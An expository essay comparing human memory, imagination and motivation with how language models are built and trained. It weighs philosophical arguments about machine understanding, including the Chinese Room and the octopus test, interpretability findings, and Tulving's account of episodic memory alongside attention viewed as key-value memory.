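# Memory, imagination and agency in humans and language models, and what the comparison shows about machine understanding

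## How language models work, and the argument that they lack what human understanding needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Such models answer questions, hold conversations and write software, and their prose could often pass for a person's. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models understand any of it. Many who think they don't argue that, unlike people, models have no memory of events they have lived through, cannot imagine scenes or possibilities, and have no motives of their own. Others reply that human brains also work largely by prediction, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Part of this dispute is about engineering, because any claim about what a model lacks assumes something about how the model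 works.

### From text to prediction

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the network processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a course at Leiden University, uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common kind of tokenizer keeps the frequent words whole and splits the rarer name, which gives seven tokens: "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually complete account of how a current model is made. The largest model it describes has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

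Suppose the text so far is "Leiden is beautiful in". The network replaces each token with a list of numbers (6,144 of them in the K2 model) and passes the lists through a stack of 61 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so that the numbers at "in" also depend on "Leiden" and "beautiful". Training fixes the weights, which are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic does. The K2 model has about 379 billion weights and uses roughly 24 billion of them to process each token. At the end, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To use made-up figures, "summer" might get 0.30, "spring" 0.25 and "the" 0.10, with the remaining 0.35 spread across the other quarter of a million tokens.

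A separate rule then picks one token. If the rule always takes the most probable token, the result is "summer" every time; if it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about a quarter of runs give "spring". The chosen token is added to the text and the whole computation runs again, now on "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where a full stop is a likely next token. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with the text that one sampling method produces from it. For instance, bland answers often come from sampling settings that favour probable tokens, not from averaging built into the model.

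A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its own output. For the largest K2 model, this is 512,000 tokens, enough for several books. Anything outside the window can affect the output only if it influenced the model's weights or is put back into the window.

### How developers train a model

The weights start out as random numbers. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, a training program runs the network over an enormous body of text and scores each prediction by how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

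loss = −ln P(next token | preceding tokens)

If the text continues with "summer" and the network gave "summer" a probability of 0.30, the loss is about 1.20. At 0.90, the loss would have been about 0.11. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. The largest K2 model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens. Grammar is enough to rule out most continuations of "Leiden is beautiful in", but a low loss on "Leiden is a city in the" requires some knowledge of geography. A model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. Not all of the text is written by people. The K2 Team's pretraining data includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

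The K2 model was pretrained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Further training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material then extended its context window to 512,000 tokens.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on example instructions paired with good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to approximate human raters' preferences. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply the score directly, say +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions,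 for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. The team then merged their weights into a single model and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning.

Lin points out that these later stages of training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. They don't just add a filter for politeness on top of a neutral model, as people sometimes imagine. The finished model still outputs one token at a time from a probability distribution, but the probabilities now reflect what earned reward in training as well as what would come next in a body of text.

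### The model and the system around it

People usually use a language model as part of a system, which combines the trained network with whatever surrounds it, such as stored notes, search tools and a program that decides what goes into the context window. The difference between the model and the system matters most for memory, where Lin distinguishes the weights, the context window and external storage. The weights hold a compressed and lossy residue of the training data and do not change during ordinary use. The context window holds the current conversation for as long as it fits. External storage holds logs, user profiles and documents, and the surrounding program copies selected pieces of these back into the window. If a chat assistant greets someone by name a month after they shared it, the name most likely came from a stored note.

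In current usage, an agent is a system that acts, which van Duijn and colleagues define as a language model plus a "harness", the code that wraps around the model and controls how it is called. A model asked whether to pack an umbrella for Leiden tomorrow has no forecast in its weights, but it can output a search request. The harness detects the request, runs the search, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing repeats until the task is done. In late 2026 developers build models for such loops. The K2 Team mixed records of agents at work into the training data from the point where it began extending the context window, and it intends the models for software engineering, extended research, file handling and customer service.

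Each call within the loop is still next-token prediction, but the system can do things that the model alone cannot. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools. A claim that language models cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether it refers to the model alone or the whole system.

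### The argument from difference

Many arguments against machine understanding share one form, which can be called the argument from difference:

1. People have capacity X.
2. Language models lack X.
3. Understanding requires X.
4. So language models do not understand.

This pattern of argument is older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, collected objections that grant machines many abilities but insist that no machine will ever, for example, have initiative, learn from experience, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He wrote that "no support is usually offered for these statements", and suspected that people were generalising from the limited machines they had met. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, asked for a stricter version from those who deny that language models are conscious. They should name a feature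 X and give good reasons to think that language models lack X and that a system without X probably isn't conscious.

Chalmers's version has no counterpart to line 1 and doesn't need one, since the conclusion follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. Line 1 only raises the suspicion that understanding may depend on X, because people have both. But people also have kidneys, which understanding doesn't require. Showing that a capacity accompanies understanding in humans falls well short of showing that understanding requires it.

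The argument rests on two claims, that language models lack X and that understanding requires X, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can check the first by testing what particular models do, inspecting the computations inside them and reading how developers built them. The answer may change with the next model or with new software around an old one. Assessing the second claim requires an account of what "understanding" means, because the word has several senses and X may matter for only some of them. It also requires cases in which X or understanding is present without the other. A person who lacks X but plainly understands would be strong evidence against the second claim, while a model's poor score on a test of X would be no evidence for it.

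X also has to mean the same thing in the claim that models lack it and the claim that understanding requires it. If X is remembering one's past exactly as people do, for example, with the feeling of having been there, it is easy to say that models lack it but hard to say why understanding should depend on it. If X is keeping some usable record of particular events, it is more plausible that understanding requires it, but a system with stored notes may have it. Much of the appeal of an argument from difference can come from using the demanding sense of X for models and the modest sense for understanding.

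### Seven fault lines

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. It begins by formally describing text generation as a random walk on a graph. The points of the graph are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the arrows between them carry learned probabilities. Given a context of tokens w₁ to wₜ, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and samples one, wₜ₊₁. The resulting path is the answer. In the Leiden example, the walk has reached "in" and moves on to "summer" or "spring" according to their probabilities.

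They call this a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the present state. That is true only if the state is the entire text so far and not just the last token, because the words likely to follow "in" are different after "Leiden is beautiful" than after "she no longer believed". With the K2 model's vocabulary and window, the number of possible full-length texts has about 2.8 million digits. No table could hold the odds for each, so the network has to compute them at each step. The random walk describes the network's output but not how it computes those odds.

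Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the network works from statistical regularities in human-produced text, not from representations of the world. In their view, generation tends towards frequent phrasings, and nothing in it corresponds to a concept or to truth. An apparent conclusion is only the point where generation stops. The same sampling process produces true and false sentences, so false ones ("hallucinations") are to be expected. On their account, larger models have sharper probabilities but still use the same kind of process.

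They then divide human judgment into seven stages, pair each with a stage in a language model, and call the difference within each pair a "fault line".

| Stage in human judgment | Counterpart in a language model | Fault line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory and social information | Text prompt | Grounding |
| Perceiving and parsing a situation | Cutting text into tokens | Parsing |
| Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Pattern recognition in embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens) | Experience |
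| Emotion, motivation and goals | Statistical inference through the network's layers | Motivation |
| Reasoning and integrating information | Integrating the text in the context | Causality |
| Monitoring one's own uncertainty and errors | Forced confidence and hallucination | Metacognitive |
| Judgment in the light of values | Probabilistic prediction | Value |

Episodic memory belongs to the experience fault. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe it as a store of specific events, with details of time and context, that people use to recognise analogies, anticipate social consequences and interpret new situations. They write that language models have "nothing like a lived past" and no structured recollection of what happened when, and that their embeddings "encode similarity, not experience". The same fault covers intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and learned concepts. The consequences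 they list are that models treat physical impossibilities as plausible, lose track of what different people believe, and blend the senses of an ambiguous word. These errors all involve physics, psychology or concepts, and none is a failure to remember an event.

The paper discusses imagined alternatives under the causality fault. People use causal models of the world to consider counterfactuals, meaning how things would have gone had something been different. The three authors argue that language models rely on correlations, and they cite studies in which performance fell substantially when models had to reason about unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. The paper does not discuss mental imagery. Quattrociocchi comes closer to it in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a Scientific American article for general readers about experiments in which people and models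 judged news sources and moral dilemmas. Quattrociocchi writes that a model can produce fluent "if-then" statements about what might have happened, but it "is not imagining anything" and only reproduces patterns in how people talk about such possibilities.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are equally categorical that language models lack motivation. In humans, emotions direct attention and signal risk, goals define what counts as success, and many of these stem from evolved concerns such as self-preservation and the fear of death. The model "does not care about truth, utility, moral implications, outcomes, or death". They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches the model to behave as if it had preferences but creates no internal state that resembles a desire or a purpose, so they reject the reply that it gives the model goals.

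They also reject the idea that adding retrieval, tools and external memory repairs the deficits. These additions may lower some error rates, but the result is "more convincing rather than more knowing". They use the term epistemia for the condition in which how plausible a text sounds replaces checking whether it is true, and a user feels they know something without having done the work of judging it. Epistemia persists even when every answer is correct. Their publications differ on where it lies. The 2025 paper calls it an architectural phenomenon rather than a psychological quirk, while the Scientific American article describes it as a flaw in how people interpret the models.

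A reply, *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), accepts the warning but objects to the comparison between matched stages. Even if the stages are left as they stand, the examples and citations in the original paper mostly support one premise of the argument from difference, that models lack these seven things. The other premise, that judgment requires them, comes from the paper's description of how people judge, and its conclusion is that models lack the mechanisms "that make human judgment possible". Whether anything that understands must have those same mechanisms depends on what understanding is.

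## What "understanding" can mean

Whether understanding requires a particular capacity depends on what "understanding" means, and researchers use the word in different ways. When a 2022 survey asked specialists in natural language processing whether training only on text could ever give a model a non-trivial understanding of language, roughly half said that it could. Mitchell and Krakauer cited that result in a 2023 review of the debate. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the review suggested that the question may have no single answer, and that language models make it necessary to distinguish between kinds of understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mitchell and Krakauer defined understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, where concepts are internal models of outside things and of oneself. A more recent framework separates accounts based on ability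 from accounts based on internal models, so the same machine can qualify as understanding when judged by its test results but not when judged by its representations.

The argument from difference requires distinguishing at least four senses of "understanding": functional, representational, explanatory and experiential. Even something as simple as the fact that a glass pushed off a table will fall can be understood in one sense but not another.

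### Four senses

Functional understanding is the ability to use information correctly across new tasks. Someone who understands in this sense that a glass pushed off a table will fall can predict the fall, move the glass away from the edge when a cat jumps up, and spot the mistake in a story where the glass stays in mid-air. We test for it by observing behaviour on new tasks, because countless texts already describe glasses falling off tables. A better test changes a detail that affects the outcome, such as gluing the glass down. Changes like this have exposed weaknesses in language models. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Models trained to reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer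 still affects their performance.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models use information consistently when screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each task, they asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases. They used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number, such as its degree of belief that a patient has the disease, and used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Because a model can be consistently wrong, these results support only one part of functional understanding.

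Representational understanding means having internal states that track what the words are about. For the glass, such a state would encode its position, change when the glass moves in the story, and affect what the system does next. Researchers look for these states with a probe, a small program trained to read a property off a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Suppose the cat in a story pushes the glass off the table. If a probe can read "floor" from the activations, they probably contain the glass's location. Van Duijn and colleagues add two cautions: a powerful probe may compute the answer itself, and the network may never use the information. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by switching the internal state back to "table". If the model then has someone pick the glass up from the table, the state affected its output.

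Explanatory understanding is grasping why something is so. The glass falls because gravity pulls it down and the table no longer holds it up. Ignoring air resistance, the time it takes is

t = √(2h/g)

where h is the height of the table and g the strength of gravity. From a table 75 centimetres high, that is about 0.4 seconds on Earth and almost a full second on the Moon. On an orbiting space station the glass would drift away from the table, because both are already falling around the Earth together. A person who knows only that glasses fall would get the space station wrong. Good evidence therefore comes from questions in which the cause changes, ideally backed by a mechanism inside the system that computes the answer from the principle. A fluent explanation is weaker evidence from a language model than from a child, since the model has met many such explanations in training.

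Experiential understanding is the conscious experience of meaning. An English speaker who hears "the glass fell" understands it at once, perhaps with a mental picture of the glass or a slight wince, but hears only noise when the same sentence is spoken in an unknown language. People can report this experience, but a model's reports of it are weak evidence because the model learned from text in which people describe theirs. Van Duijn and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure of consciousness in models. Researchers instead check a system's design for properties that theories of consciousness treat as indicators, so the result is only as reliable as those theories.

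### Where memory, imagination and motivation enter

| Understanding | Memory | Imagination | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | General knowledge, plus whatever the task requires | Only if the task requires it | No |
| Representational | Keeping track of changes | No | No, though some theories require a function |
| Explanatory | General knowledge | Working out alternatives, but not mental pictures | No |
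| Experiential | Disputed | Often present, but not part of the definition | Disputed |

None of the four definitions requires episodic memory. A person can know that glasses fall, track where a glass is and explain why it fell without recalling any particular broken glass. People may still come to understand things through such memories, but that would not make the memories a requirement for understanding.

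Explanatory understanding is the kind that most plausibly requires imagination. Understanding why the glass fell partly means knowing what would have happened if the table had been wider or gravity weaker, so by definition it includes some ability to work out alternatives. Working them out doesn't always require a mental picture, since the Moon calculation above can be done without one.

The role of motivation in understanding is less clear. On some theories, an internal state represents a glass only if it has the function of representing glasses, so that activating it for a vase is a mistake. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, accept an argument that training gives a model's states such functions because it selects them for their effects. If so, these states can be correct or mistaken without the model wanting anything. One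 could also argue that nothing can feel meaningful to a being that cares about nothing, but that is a theory about where experience comes from and needs a separate argument.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that a program cannot understand comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. The philosopher's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, it could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and Searle follows the rules and passes back symbols that turn out to be good answers. The argument runs:

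1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. The answers could be as good as a native speaker's.
3. The person would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The main reply, the systems reply, accepts that the person doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system may. That system includes the person, the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise everything else in the system and work outside the room. The person would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

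This answer assumes that people must understand whatever a system inside them understands, which a defender of the systems reply can reject. Someone who had memorised the program might host a process that understands Chinese without having access to what it understands, just as people have no access to most of what their brains do. Searle considered this possibility and objected that the Chinese subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether it would know more than that. Searle was right that the systems reply doesn't show that the system understands, but it does show that the person's ignorance is poor evidence that the system doesn't.

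Searle accepted that machines can think. He argued that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. But he denied that anything understands solely because it runs the right program, even one that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. His argument therefore applies as much to a neural network as to Schank's hand-written rules.

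Searle grants functional understanding in the second premise. His conclusion concerns intentionality, the property of being about something, which comes closest to representational understanding. The appeal of the third premise, however, comes from what it is like to be the person in the room staring at meaningless shapes, which is a fact about experience. Searle linked intentionality to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject this link can hold that a program could produce understanding without producing consciousness.

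### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed a related argument directly at language models. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A asks for help in fending off a bear, or sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, and the octopus is lost, having never come across bears, coconuts or catapults. Behind the story is an argument about learning:

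1. Meaning is the link between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate with them.
2. Text contains only the forms.
3. A system cannot learn that link from the forms alone.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller concluded that such a system "has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text there is. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) traces this conclusion to the definition in the first premise. If understanding is connecting forms to communicative intents, a system that handles only forms fails to understand by definition, whatever its test results.

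The story also includes a prediction about behaviour, which has held up poorly. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) grants that an octopus with only A and B's messages to learn from could not go beyond them, but then considers one that has also spent 20 years tapping the transatlantic internet cable. That octopus would have read a great deal about bears, and would be much closer to a model trained on trillions of tokens. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells the story so that the people on the islands never notice the switch, and still holds that the octopus's messages lack any meaning of their own. The retelling drops the claim about functional understanding and keeps only the one about representational understanding.

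The main reply to that remaining claim is an objection to the third premise. How people arrange words depends partly on how the world is arranged, so patterns in text may preserve some of the world's structure. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two supporting findings. In models trained only on text, the internal arrangement of colour words matches the arrangement of colours in human perception. Another study gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a few examples of direction words in a grid drawn with text characters. The model extended them correctly to other direction words, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews similar matches between representations that different systems learned independently, and argues that these matches undermine the claim that grounding requires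 sensory training.

Still, a matching structure does not by itself determine what a representation is about. A street plan without names might fit two different towns. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this as a separate question from whether models understand language. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Mandelkern and Linzen propose that words get their reference from the community that uses them. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they inherited the name from others who use it. A model trained on the community's writing may inherit reference in the same way.

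The second premise is also weaker than it was in 2020. Many models now process images and sound, and an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets some feedback on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this feedback mostly arrives as text in the context window and changes the model's weights only if developers train on it. Whether words need a body to give them meaning is a further dispute, which is more about perception and action than about text.

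### Looking for understanding inside the network

Beckmann and Queloz try to make such questions testable with findings from mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of computations inside neural networks. They draw on a philosophical tradition that defines understanding something as grasping how its parts or aspects connect. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of connection and its own mechanism.

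At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a model connects the different ways one thing can appear. It does this through a feature, a direction in the space of the network's activations that stands for a particular thing or property. The main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model made by Anthropic. Researchers found a feature that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. They then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. The model had previously answered that it had no physical form, but now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature influences the output and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge. A feature for a drinking glass would have to meet the same conditions, responding to "tumbler", to the Spanish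 "vaso" and to a photograph, and changing what the model writes when researchers turn it up.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features as facts. When the bridge feature is active, learned weights in later parts of the network can activate a feature for San Francisco. Experiments that interfere with these parts confirm that models recall facts mainly there. Some facts change, such as the position of the glass. Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the moves of a board game, keeps an internal record of the board as play proceeds, which is evidence that a model can track such changes.

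The highest level is principled understanding, in which a single rule connects many facts. It relies on a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a reusable computation. The clearest case is a tiny network trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. At first the network memorised its training examples, so it scored 100% on those but poorly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%.

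The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle with 113 steps, so that adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other, and going past 113 brings it back to the start. It scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and each k is a different speed of rotation. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 gets the maximum of 1 at every speed. At k = 1 the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, almost as much, but at higher speeds it falls behind, and adding up five speeds picks out 13. By switching off either this circuit or everything else, the researchers could follow the circuit as it formed and see the memorised answers fade. The change happened only when training penalised large weights, which rewards a compact solution.

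Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. This is debatable, because a mechanical adding machine also applies a rule that covers every sum, and Searle used it as an example of something that understands nothing. The network differs from the machine because it found the rule itself, from examples, and replaced a list of facts with it. But finding and using a rule may not amount to grasping why the rule holds. The first two levels fit representational understanding better, and none of the three concerns experience.

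They have reservations too, partly because the best examples are so small. A board game has a fixed number of squares and no hidden information, so a model that can track one may not be able to track the wider world. Researchers also still disagree about how reliably the tools for finding features identify the ones a model actually uses.

Beckmann and Queloz's more serious worry is that large models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. To add 36 and 59, a 2024 Claude model combines one mechanism that puts the answer near 92 with others that work out its final digit. In logic problems, researchers found a circuit that processes the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it, so the model tends to reject valid arguments with implausible premises. People rely on shortcuts too, but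 Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that behaviour which would show understanding in a person may not show it in a model.

They compare the result to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes a jury that works in relays, where only the notes each panel leaves on a shared table persist. The jury reaches a verdict, but the understanding behind it isn't located in any single part of the jury. This makes it hard to answer yes or no when asked whether "the model" understands. Defenders of the systems reply face a similar difficulty, because they also have to locate understanding in a whole whose parts lack it.

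Beckmann and Queloz also separate "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle on the spot. They judged models weak at fluid understanding because the models struggled with ARC, a series of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. That evidence is out of date, because models trained to reason step by step have scored far higher on these puzzles than earlier language models.

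### Functional and experiential understanding

Lin makes one distinction, between functional and human-like understanding, where Beckmann and Queloz make several. Functional understanding is "the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks". Lin grants that current models have a substantial amount of it in bounded domains, where they generalise systematically, learn from examples in the context window and reason in several steps. Lin describes human-like understanding as embodied and experiential, and says that models lack it because they have no body, do not keep learning during use, and have no stable internal state that would support it.

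The line is useful in practice because it lets people describe what a system can do without implying that it has beliefs or feelings, and it blocks the inference from "not like a human" to "no understanding at all". But the human side combines three properties that could occur separately: having a body, learning continuously and consciously experiencing meaning. Lin does not argue separately that the experience requires the other two. Explanatory understanding has no obvious place on either side. Lin also writes that the framework does not settle whether models "genuinely understand".

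The two accounts lead to different tests. Lin would ask which tasks a system performs reliably and whether its performance survives changes to the prompt and the setting. Beckmann and Queloz hold that even broad success at such tasks cannot reveal whether a few unifying principles or many shortcuts produced it. Two models might answer every ordinary question about falling glasses correctly, one because it tracks what supports what, and the other because it has learned thousands of separate rules about glasses, cups, shelves and cats. Both would have functional understanding by Lin's criterion until someone found a question that separated them, such as one about a glass on the space station. Beckmann and Queloz would want to examine the models' internal workings before anyone asked such a question.

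## Episodic memory in people and in language models

Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that language models have nothing like a lived past and no structured recollection of what happened when. Some researchers have tested the second claim directly. The first depends on what counts as episodic memory, and the psychologist who introduced the term changed its definition considerably over thirty years.

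### Tulving's definitions

Endel Tulving proposed the concept of episodic memory in a 1972 book chapter. He later recalled that the idea came out of a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, where several speakers used a new term, "semantic memory", in papers about how people understand language. Semantic memory didn't seem to be the kind of memory that psychologists had been studying since the 1880s, so the older kind needed a name too.

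According to Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, Tulving defined episodic memory in 1972 as a system that "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events" and about how those events relate in time and space. He described semantic memory as a "mental thesaurus" of words, their meanings and the rules for using them, and later widened it to include knowledge of the world in general. Knowing that glasses break when they hit a tiled floor is semantic memory, while remembering that you knocked one off the kitchen table last Tuesday is episodic. Semantic memory doesn't include how a person learned something. Few people, for example, could say when they found out that glasses break.

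By 1983 Tulving had decided that the standard laboratory experiments, in which people study a list of words and then try to recall it, did not test episodic memory after all. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, explains that the experiments usually tested only memory for "what", while episodic memory also concerns "where" and "when", and that they left out the experience of remembering. A person who remembers last Tuesday's accident is aware of it as part of their own past, which Tulving called autonoetic (self-knowing) awareness. Knowing a fact involves "noetic" awareness, without a return to an earlier moment. By 2002, Tulving considered the essence of episodic memory to be the combination of a self, autonoetic awareness and a subjective sense of time.

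This later requirement makes episodic memory much harder to test. Suppose a person correctly says that a list they saw an hour ago included the word "legend". They would give the same answer whether they remember seeing the word or just know that it was there, so psychologists ask them which it was. That method is of little use with a language model, because its reports of its own experience are weak evidence.

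Scrub jays hide food and later search for it according to what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. Tulving accepted these findings but called the ability "episodic-like" because they did not show that the birds re-experienced hiding the food. A language model could likewise pass every test of memory for what, where and when without having episodic memory in Tulving's later sense.

### Five properties

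Engineers need a definition that they can build to. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that agents built on language models need episodic memory, leave re-experiencing out and list five functional properties. The first three concern how the memory works:

- It lasts indefinitely (long-term storage).
- The agent can answer questions about its contents and reason with them (explicit reasoning).
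- One exposure is enough to form it (single-shot learning).

The other two concern what it contains. It holds details of a particular event (instance-specific content) and ties them to when, where and why that event happened (contextual relations).

Pink and colleagues rated several methods of storing information in each part of a system. The table condenses their ratings.

| Property | Weights | Context window | External store |
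| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term storage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explicit reasoning | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Single-shot learning | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Instance-specific content | Depends on the method | Yes | Unclear |
| Contextual relations | No | Yes | Partly at best |

They rated human memory on the same five properties. Semantic memory is long-term and explicit but has none of the other three, which is close to the pattern for the weights. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has every property except long-term storage, exactly like the context window. So a language model on its own has rough counterparts of semantic and working memory, but it lacks a way to store the contents of its working memory long-term without losing the details.

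An external store is meant to fill that gap. Its ratings date from early 2025 and mostly concern systems that cut documents into chunks and look up the relevant ones. Researchers had rarely tested such systems on events that occur only once, which is why the rating there is "unclear". A program that writes a dated note after every conversation should do better on single events, but it keeps only the details in its notes. If a user tells an assistant that she is moving a product launch to May because a supplier has gone bankrupt, and the note reads "launch moved to May", the assistant cannot give the reason when she asks for it in April. Pink and colleagues object to stores of this kind because the designers must specify in advance which kinds of context will matter.

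### Attention as a memory

The context window does so well in the table because of attention, the operation that mixes information between positions in a text. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe it as a memory that keeps two records of each item. The key is for finding the item, like an entry in a book's index, and the value is its content, like the text on the page. To retrieve something, the network computes a query, compares it with every key and returns a blend of the values, in which the best matches count most:

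weight of item n: αₙ = exp(q·kₙ / √D) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √D)

retrieved content = Σₙ αₙvₙ

Here q is the query, kₙ and vₙ are the key and value of item n, and D is the number of entries in each. The dot product q·kₙ multiplies q and kₙ entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the query and key are similar. The exponential function exaggerates the differences between strong and weak matches.

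A simplified example uses the text "The glass is on the table. The book is on the shelf. The glass is on the". We assume that D is 4 and that only the items at "table" and "shelf" matter. In each key or query, the first number stands for the glass, the second for the book and the third for being a place. Real keys are longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

| Item | Key | q·k, with q = (2, 0, 2, 0) | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
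| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "table" | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.88 |
| "shelf" | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.12 |

If the value at "table" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the value at "shelf" is (0, 1, 0, 0), the network retrieves (0.88, 0.12, 0, 0), which is mostly the value at "table". If the text had ended with "The book is on the", the query would have been (0, 2, 2, 0) and the two weights would have swapped, even though the stored items were the same.

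Each layer contains many copies of this operation, called attention heads, each with its own keys and values. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes how the model keeps these keys and values in a cache and adds new ones with each token it generates. The weights determine how the network computes the keys and values, but they do not change when it stores new ones. This is why the model can retrieve the glass after a single mention, and why the record is lost when the context window ends.

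The weights can also be described as a key-value memory. Gershman and colleagues present a proof that, after training, a simple (linear) layer of a network computes the same outputs as a memory holding one item for every training example. The key is the input the layer received, and the value is the correction that training made. In that sense, the layer keeps every example. But training adds all the corrections into one set of weights, much as a till adds purchases to a running total, so it is hard to recover a particular example, and the weights don't record when training used it.

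### The comparison with the brain

Gershman and colleagues propose that human memory is divided in a similar way. They suggest that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores the keys, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the values. Their proposal builds on an older theory that the hippocampus indexes memories held elsewhere.

One kind of evidence they offer is that people often fail to find a memory that is still there. In experiments by Richard Shiffrin, people studied a series of lists and then tried to recall the one before the most recent. Their success depended on the length of that list, not the length of the one after it, so the later words had not simply pushed out the earlier ones. In another study, people learned where words appeared. Over time they could place fewer of the words, but they placed those as precisely as before.

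Experiments on rats suggest that recalling a particular event depends on the hippocampus. Rats that had received a shock in one enclosure froze only in that enclosure the next day, but a week later they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the first enclosure made their fear specific to it again, except in rats with a damaged hippocampus.

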